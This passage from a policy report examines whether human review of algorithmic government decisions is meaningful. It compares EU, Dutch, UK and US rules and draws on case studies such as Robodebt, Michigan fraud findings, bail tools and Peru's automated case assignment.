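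In its consultation draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority put more weight than the ICO does on what reviewers know. It asked whether they have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. A reviewer might notice that a suspiciously large amount is due to a misplaced comma, or that an address is missing because it is protected. If reviewers have no room to consider such things, the decision may still count as solely automated. An official who sees only a score and the data behind it may therefore fail the test, however long she spends reviewing them.

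The EDPS checklist for EU institutions is the most specific about which numbers to collect, but it is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance.

| | Evidence to keep | Override rate | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft chapter, March 2026 | How a person was involved in each decision | Not named | No minimum, but review must come before the decision takes effect | Not named |
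| Dutch guidance, July 2025 | Governance policies and monitoring results | Named | Suitable timing | Manageable |
| EDPS checklist, May 2026 | Overrides, decision logs, test results, and how often reviewers agree with each other | Named | Average reaction time | Maximum for each shift |

The ICO's record is the most useful for a claimant challenging one decision, while the Dutch and EDPS figures are better for finding an office where review has become a formality, so an agency needs both. To show that it meets the ICO's five criteria, the agency would also have to keep the time of each review, the documents the reviewer opened, her reasons, her training record and proof that the software let her change the result.

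### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and how people use them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

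Article 14 usefully names automation bias, but awareness of it is a weak protection. An agency can prove that its staff attended a course on automation bias without knowing whether they now read the files. Awareness also does nothing about other causes of deference, such as heavy caseloads. Article 14 sets no override rate, review time or maximum workload.

An amendment has postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI. EU governments gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

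Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on human review of these decisions, and it may change too. The article has been read as a prohibition, and Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change that reading. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed a negotiating position on wider amendments to the GDPR in October 2026.

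### The American dispute over a "principal basis"

US federal agencies apply a different test under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

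The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has not classified several immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. DHS argues that staff do not fully rely on the outputs when they decide what to do. That test is easier to pass than the memorandum's, which is whether an output is a principal basis for the decision. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an output could be one even if an official also used her own judgment.

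Froude argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. This claim is too broad to settle the dispute, because an output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Caseworkers in Douglas County saw risk scores and almost always kept the decision they had already made.

Her example of surveillance towers on the border is stronger. The towers' software decides whether an object is probably a person and alerts border agents. DHS says the software "merely alerts" agents to things it can detect. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. Once there, agents can look at the person and decide what to do, but they can't reconsider the places where the software raised no alert. This is agenda control, and reviewing each alert doesn't remove it. DHS could provide better evidence by publishing how many encounters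 began with an alert and how often agents took no action after one.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

DHS's argument is an example of the loophole that Green (2022) describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 20 of which restrict solely automated decisions. He considers such restrictions the least demanding of the three approaches he found.

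He contends that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools look safe without protecting anyone. Agencies and vendors can adopt a controversial algorithm because a human will check it, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

The evidence for the first step is more mixed than Green suggests. The finding that judges did worse than their algorithm supports him. But Allegheny's screeners partly made up for wrong scores, and Dane County's commissioners made better decisions than their tool would have made alone. The word "reliably" matters here, because a safeguard that works in one county and fails in another is a poor basis for a general law.

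The second step is stronger and doesn't require reviewers to be incompetent. The American dispute shows that presuming that review works is enough to let an agency avoid proving it.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would still allow algorithms and human reviewers. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that they could do the job. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after gaining approval through a democratic process.

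Green's plan might have stopped Robodebt, because a public justification would have let outsiders question whether averaging was lawful. But an official misled the colleagues preparing the scheme's Cabinet proposal, which shows a weakness in the plan. Approval before launch also can't establish how reviewers will behave two years later, when caseloads have grown or experienced staff have left, so the agency would have to repeat the exercise with evidence from actual use.

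### The case for strengthening review

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) accept part of Green's argument. They say the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate. Where it is, they still want humans involved in individual decisions, with dedicated staff who have the time, training and support to overrule the software. They also say that people who receive benefits should have a say in whether and how agencies use it.

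They attribute poor review largely to poor conditions, which agencies can change. A reviewer with 9 minutes per draft may fail where one with 30 would succeed, so the first reviewer's failure doesn't prove that review is useless. The evidence from Poland's job centres supports this.

But they also acknowledge that research gives no concrete answers about which kind of oversight suits benefits work or what training reviewers need. They nevertheless state that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces the likelihood of harm, citing Green's article, which argues nearly the opposite.

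The two sides differ most over what an agency should do while the evidence is missing. Green would make it wait, whereas Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would have it provide the resources for review and monitor the results. For a tool that refuses subsistence payments, Green's approach seems safer, because if review failed, claimants would be wrongly refused money before the agency found out. The case for waiting is weaker if the existing process is itself slow or unfair. Providing more resources for review also reduces the savings that made the software attractive, so an agency should include that cost when it first justifies using the software.

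### When an indicator becomes a target

A regulator could try to avoid these arguments by requiring a minimum override rate, such as 5%. The two offices in the earlier example each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, so each would have to override 30 more.

Officials in office A already reject every recommendation they disagree with, so they can reach the target only by rejecting 30 they agree with. Officials in office B defer in 180 cases, so they could comply by acting on 30 of their doubts, but it would be quicker to reject 30 recommendations at random. If one in ten of the accepted recommendations is wrong, and each decision is a simple yes or no, random rejection would correct about 3 mistakes and introduce 27 new ones. The target therefore harms office A, which was already deliberating, and office B can meet it without deliberating.

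Managers could meet the target without any change in how officials behave. If they lowered the software's threshold so that it recommended refusal in more doubtful cases, officials would override it more often because its advice had become worse. Since the EDPS regards frequent intervention as a sign of a defective system, an agency that met a high minimum override rate could be providing evidence that its own software is defective.

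A minimum reading time has a different side effect, which is to shift time from hard cases to easy ones. The official who decides 90 easy cases in 1 minute each and 10 hard ones in 50 minutes each spends 590 minutes in total. If the regulator requires 4 minutes for every case, the easy ones take 360 minutes. With no extra staff time, she has 230 minutes left for the hard ones, or 23 minutes each. Every case now meets the standard, but the cases that most need deliberation get less than half as much time as before.

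An official could also meet a four-minute minimum review time by opening a file, answering her email for four minutes and then approving the recommendation. An auditor might notice that many reviews end a few seconds after the minimum, but staff could learn to vary the times. Combining the minimum with a target rejection rate wouldn't help much, because an official could meet both by waiting four minutes each time and rejecting every twentieth recommendation.

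Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to control it. This could happen to legal tests as well as numerical targets. If courts treated refusal "in almost all cases" as the sign of an automated decision, a bank could approve a few more small loans to people with low scores and leave its process otherwise unchanged.

Regulators can reduce the problem by using override rates and review times to choose which offices to inspect, without setting a pass mark. A cap on workload is also harder for staff to fake, because it limits what managers can demand of them. It gives officials time to deliberate, though they may not use it. To check whether they deliberate, a regulator would need tests that depend on the contents of the file, such as blind reviews of recommendations that officials had accepted. The EDPS checklist partly meets this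 need with a periodic test of how staff decide without the software.

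## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of these agencies' records hold some sign of how much officials influenced the decisions, and each sign missed something important.

| Case | Form of displacement | Indicator | Value | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Deference to a proposed profile | Override rate | 0.58% at first, later below 4% | Answers that counsellors chose to get the profile they wanted |
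| Robodebt, Australia | No human step for most debts | Review rate | Low by design, no exact figure | Officers who opened a file but had little basis for rejecting the average |
| Michigan fraud findings | No human step | Review rate | 0% of 40,195 automated findings, 36% overall | Mistakes by investigators, 44% of whose findings the state reversed |
| UK immigration enforcement | Narrowed options and selected cases | Override rate | Recorded for IPIC but not published | Outcomes that EMRT never offered, such as ending monitoring |
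| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected files and rules fixed in advance | Share of selected applications in which officials cut or stopped the benefit | 60–70% | Discriminatory selection and demands out of proportion to the error |
| Allegheny County child protection | Deference to a default | Override rate | 34% | Whether staff overrode the right defaults |
| Colorado child protection trial | Deference to a score | Share of reports investigated | About 30% with or without the score | A better choice of children to investigate |
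| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Deference to a recommendation | Override rate | 18% | About 90% of judges chose worse than the algorithm |
| Bail in Dane County | Deference to a recommendation | Disagreement with the tool | 30.1% with the score hidden, 24.5% with it shown | Whether bail would have changed what defendants did |
| UK asylum summaries | Facts narrowed by a summary | Time saved | 23 minutes per case | Which evidence officials stopped reading |
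| Nevada benefit appeals | Deference to a draft | Expected review time | 10–30 minutes | Whether referees had a view before opening the draft |

The override rates can't be ranked against each other because Poland's covers every profile, while Allegheny's covers only reports that triggered the default. Most of what the last column lists came to light through a survey in Poland, a second look at the files in Michigan, a software fault in Allegheny and hospital records in Colorado, rather than through agencies' routine figures. Only the bail trials in Dane County and Utah show directly how often officials deciding without the tool would have disagreed with it.

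### What went with deference and what went with independence

The type of work may explain the differences. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina's review of 21 studies, concludes that officials lose most discretion where decisions were already standardised, as in employment services, and least in policing. The pattern is plausible, but the review includes only one study of policing and one of the courts. It also treats Poland's low override rate as proof that counsellors had no practical power, although the survey there suggests that they agreed with most profiles. Portugal's employment service is an exception to the pattern, because staff kept control over decisions when the tool was immature and ran on data from 2009 and 2010.

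The effort needed to disagree with a tool seems to affect whether staff defer to it, but it isn't the only factor. Polish counsellors had to type a justification and almost never overrode the tool. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report, and still closed a third of them. None of these studies randomly varied the effort, so the evidence linking it to deference comes from individual cases. The nearest causal evidence is Kentucky's natural experiment, in which a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, perhaps because it changed who would take the blame.

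The effect of heavy workloads is just as hard to interpret. Polish counsellors had a few minutes per person and followed the tool. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had a few minutes per case, yet they overrode their algorithm often and mostly badly. An official in a hurry can fall back on the software or on her own habits, and only the first looks like deference. Evidence on experience is also limited. Newer screeners in Allegheny followed the score slightly more closely, but experience made no detectable difference to whether a judge outperformed the algorithm.

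The most consistent pattern across the cases is that staff were better able to correct the tool's errors when they had information it lacked. Allegheny's screeners could see the family's records and partly made up for wrong scores, while Robodebt's officers and Michigan's investigators often lacked the weekly or fortnightly earnings data that would have exposed the error. The Allegheny fault comes close to an experiment, though the errors were not random. Robodebt and Michigan are single cases with no comparison group.

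However, people can still make mistakes when they have the information. Putri and Syahrina describe a study of legal preparation in which paralegals identified judges' decisions correctly 67% of the time without a tool and 48% of the time with one. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 that found most errors arose where an expert system supported only part of a decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily there.

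Most evidence about supervisors comes from interviews and official documents. Polish staff feared trouble if someone later questioned an override, and the Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting recommendations. Neither source can show how much a supervisor's attitude affects decisions.

Officials also learn about some errors, such as a judge's mistaken releases, but not others. Allegheny's screeners were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. This fits the same pattern, but the evidence comes from one county.

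### A second study of overrides that made decisions worse

Most judges in the bail study did worse than their algorithm, but this could have been specific to one city's courts. Sweden's employment service provides a second test. Its software predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends either independent search or a support programme. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. An online booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could use the same method as the bail study.

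The test compared caseworkers with the tool by how many of the people each left to search alone found work, since a caseworker who reserves support for those who need it will leave the most employable people on their own. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool, even though the tool was weak, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly against 57% for random guessing.

Caseworkers may have had a different aim, such as giving places to the people a programme would help most. Rambjer finds some support for this. When caseworkers wrote that they were overriding a recommendation because someone had good job prospects, their choices were better than random. But overrides lowered employment overall, so a different aim doesn't justify the average override.

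The Swedish service also made it harder to overrule the tool in some cases than in others. Caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting the tool's recommendation of job-search assistance, and they needed a committee's approval to give that assistance to someone the tool had not picked. Rambjer did not test whether these requirements improved decisions.

### When officials ration their disagreements

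An official who can't fight every recommendation may save her objections for the cases that matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, turn this into a mathematical model based on homelessness services. A default rule gives a scarce place to the neediest household. The caseworker can see when another household would gain more from it, but she has a fixed number of overrides. She should use one when

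Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here Δ is the gain from overriding now, τ is the number of decisions left including this one, and k is the number of overrides left. V is the best total result she can expect with the numbers of decisions and overrides in the brackets. The right-hand side is therefore the value of keeping an override for later.

Suppose she has one override and two decisions left. Overriding in the next case is equally likely to gain 10 or nothing, so saving the override is worth 5 on average. If overriding today would gain only 4, she should follow the rule, even though she thinks it is wrong here. Her choice counts as deference, although she has weighed the case and has a good reason.

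How often the caseworker should override depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on how large they are. If every gain were ten times larger, the value of waiting would also be ten times larger, and she would make the same choice. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. She should save her overrides if a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them more steadily if most gains are similar. A low override rate in a high-stakes office could therefore be sensible rationing. However, few agencies set an explicit quota k, and a supervisor's tolerance for overrides is harder to measure.

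Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with placements in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing without an algorithm. The researchers trained a short decision tree on the placements to infer the caseworkers' usual practice, and counted placements that departed from that practice as overrides.

Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 departures, was associated with 19% lower odds of this kind of override. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. These patterns fit the model but don't confirm it, because households that wait over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday. An override rate can change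 because beds became free, even if staff think as carefully as before.

### The missing baseline

Officials used rules of thumb, checklists and hurried reading long before they had algorithms. Before computers, for example, officials who handled Dutch student grants had wide discretion and often knew the students, whom they sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials also gave women smaller grants because women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. The officials gave these students individual attention but did little careful weighing of reasons.

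Poland's job centres had a similar reputation before profiling. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics said the earlier system was opaque, varied by region and favoured better-skilled people for places on programmes. Defenders of the algorithm presented it as the solution to these problems.

Showing that a tool has reduced deliberation requires a comparison with work done without it, and few of the cases in this report have a good one. If an auditor finds only that officials properly weigh a quarter of their cases today, she can't tell whether the share used to be a half or a tenth.

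| Type of comparison | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Randomised access to the tool | Child protection in Colorado and Northampton County; bail in Dane County and Utah |
| Before and after | Child protection in Allegheny County; procedures and caseloads under Robodebt |
| Natural experiment with and without the tool | Bail in Kentucky; child protection in a western US county |
| Comparison group not chosen at random | UK asylum pilots; US disability appeals |
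| Officials against a simulated algorithm, with the tool always present | Bail in the mid-Atlantic city; Swedish employment service |
| No comparison with work done without the tool | Polish profiling; Michigan; UK enforcement tools; Dutch childcare benefits; Nevada |

Even the randomised studies mostly measured decisions and their results, which can change while deliberation stays the same. The Colorado trial came closest to measuring deliberation, using the length of teams' discussions and the notes from them, and found no reduction. But it covered only one county, where teams discuss cases aloud, and an official who approves drafts alone could behave quite differently.

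The evidence that human deliberation was lost is clearest for Robodebt, because officers had previously investigated the mismatch behind every debt. But before the scheme, most of the people it affected would not have been investigated or given a debt.

### Discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis describe the change in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through software that structures the case and proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and staff build the system, manage it or answer complaints.

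Dutch student grants went through all three stages. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law replaced these officials with clerks who typed in the data from forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves, and the clerks began to disappear too.

The work of interpreting the law's vague terms passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts. For example, an administrative court rejected an interpretation of the travel expense rules that they had written into the student-grant software. Bovens and Zouridis regard these people as the new policy makers.

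In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that the shift had gone further. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Data analysts had also gained influence by looking for patterns that suggest whom to check. Zouridis and colleagues make no claims about social work or courts, limiting their argument to large agencies that process routine decisions. That limit fits the cases here, since child protection staff and judges kept much more influence than anyone had over Michigan's automated fraud findings.

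Discretion in these agencies has moved to designers, but deliberation about individual cases has not, because designers don't see individual claims. A designer may think hard about the rule, but that is closer to writing legislation, which is why Bovens and Zouridis treat control over designers as a political question. How much deliberation disappeared depends on what the officials had been doing, and little was lost when software replaced a guess about sewing.

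Front-line staff also keep some discretion, but it becomes harder to see. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that profiling still required Polish counsellors to make many judgments about people, without any legal rules to guide them. The designers are sometimes officials rather than programmers. In Poland, the labour ministry redrew the boundaries between profiles.

The first argument for moving discretion upwards is consistency. Software applies the same rules to every student, whether or not the student came by car. If a rule is wrong, one correction can fix it for everyone. An agency can also publish its rules, which it could not do with the prejudices of several hundred officials. Bovens and Zouridis recommend publication so that citizens can check their own decisions and challenge the designers' interpretation.

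The argument against automating decisions is that a rule can't respond to facts its designers left out. When Dutch prosecutors handled speeding fines, they could reduce one if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The automated system that replaced them did not allow this. A designer's mistake also affects everyone at once, as Robodebt's averaging did, and can be hard to undo. Zouridis and colleagues found systems in which staff could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

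Making decision rules open has proved harder in practice than in theory. In the child benefit and tax systems, the rules had become so entangled in old software that even IT experts could not isolate them. An agency in that position has given up individual attention to cases and still lacks open rules.

Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses and a guarantee that staff will assess anyone's individual situation on request. These safeguards would help people who know something has gone wrong and can say so, but many of those accused in Michigan did not find out in time to appeal. Moving discretion to designers is therefore easier to defend for conditions such as a child's age than for decisions where the law requires an official to judge intent or weigh competing interests.

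### Replacing managers' judgment in Peru

Agencies can also automate the choice of who handles a case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment on this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA. The experiment ran in the second half of 2023 and included 1,405 cases against companies and 95 legal analysts, who draft the charges and propose fines.

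Managers had traditionally decided which analyst got which case. The agency's algorithm instead spread cases evenly, put those closest to their legal deadline first, and estimated how many each analyst could finish. It made a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then deleted the lists for a randomly chosen group and asked managers to assign those cases themselves, so that both groups' cases came from the same pool.

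By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases managers assigned and 38% of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that the algorithm's cases were 5 percentage points less likely to be finished, although they had predicted the opposite. The evidence is only moderate, because the adjusted result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07 in a test suited to the small number of analysts) and the unadjusted difference could easily be due to chance.

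The likely reason is that managers knew their staff. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm largely did not. Most of the loss seems to have come from complex cases, though that estimate is less certain than the overall one. The experiment found no detectable effect on fines or on how often companies appealed.

The trial removed the managers' judgment, which reflected information about people's abilities that was not in the agency's data. The usual indicators would have missed this loss, because every analyst could still weigh the evidence and propose a different fine. The trial may have exaggerated the value of the managers' judgment, because they had fewer analysts to think about than usual and the agency had just hired dozens of temporary staff whose abilities varied widely.

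The agency also tested a more limited use of the software, showing analysts a suggested completion date for some randomly chosen cases. This raised completion by about 4 points. The gain appeared mainly in cases assigned by managers rather than by the algorithm, although this difference could be due to chance. Managers could not amend the algorithm's lists, so the experiment did not test whether a manager who revised the algorithm's list would have done better than either alone.
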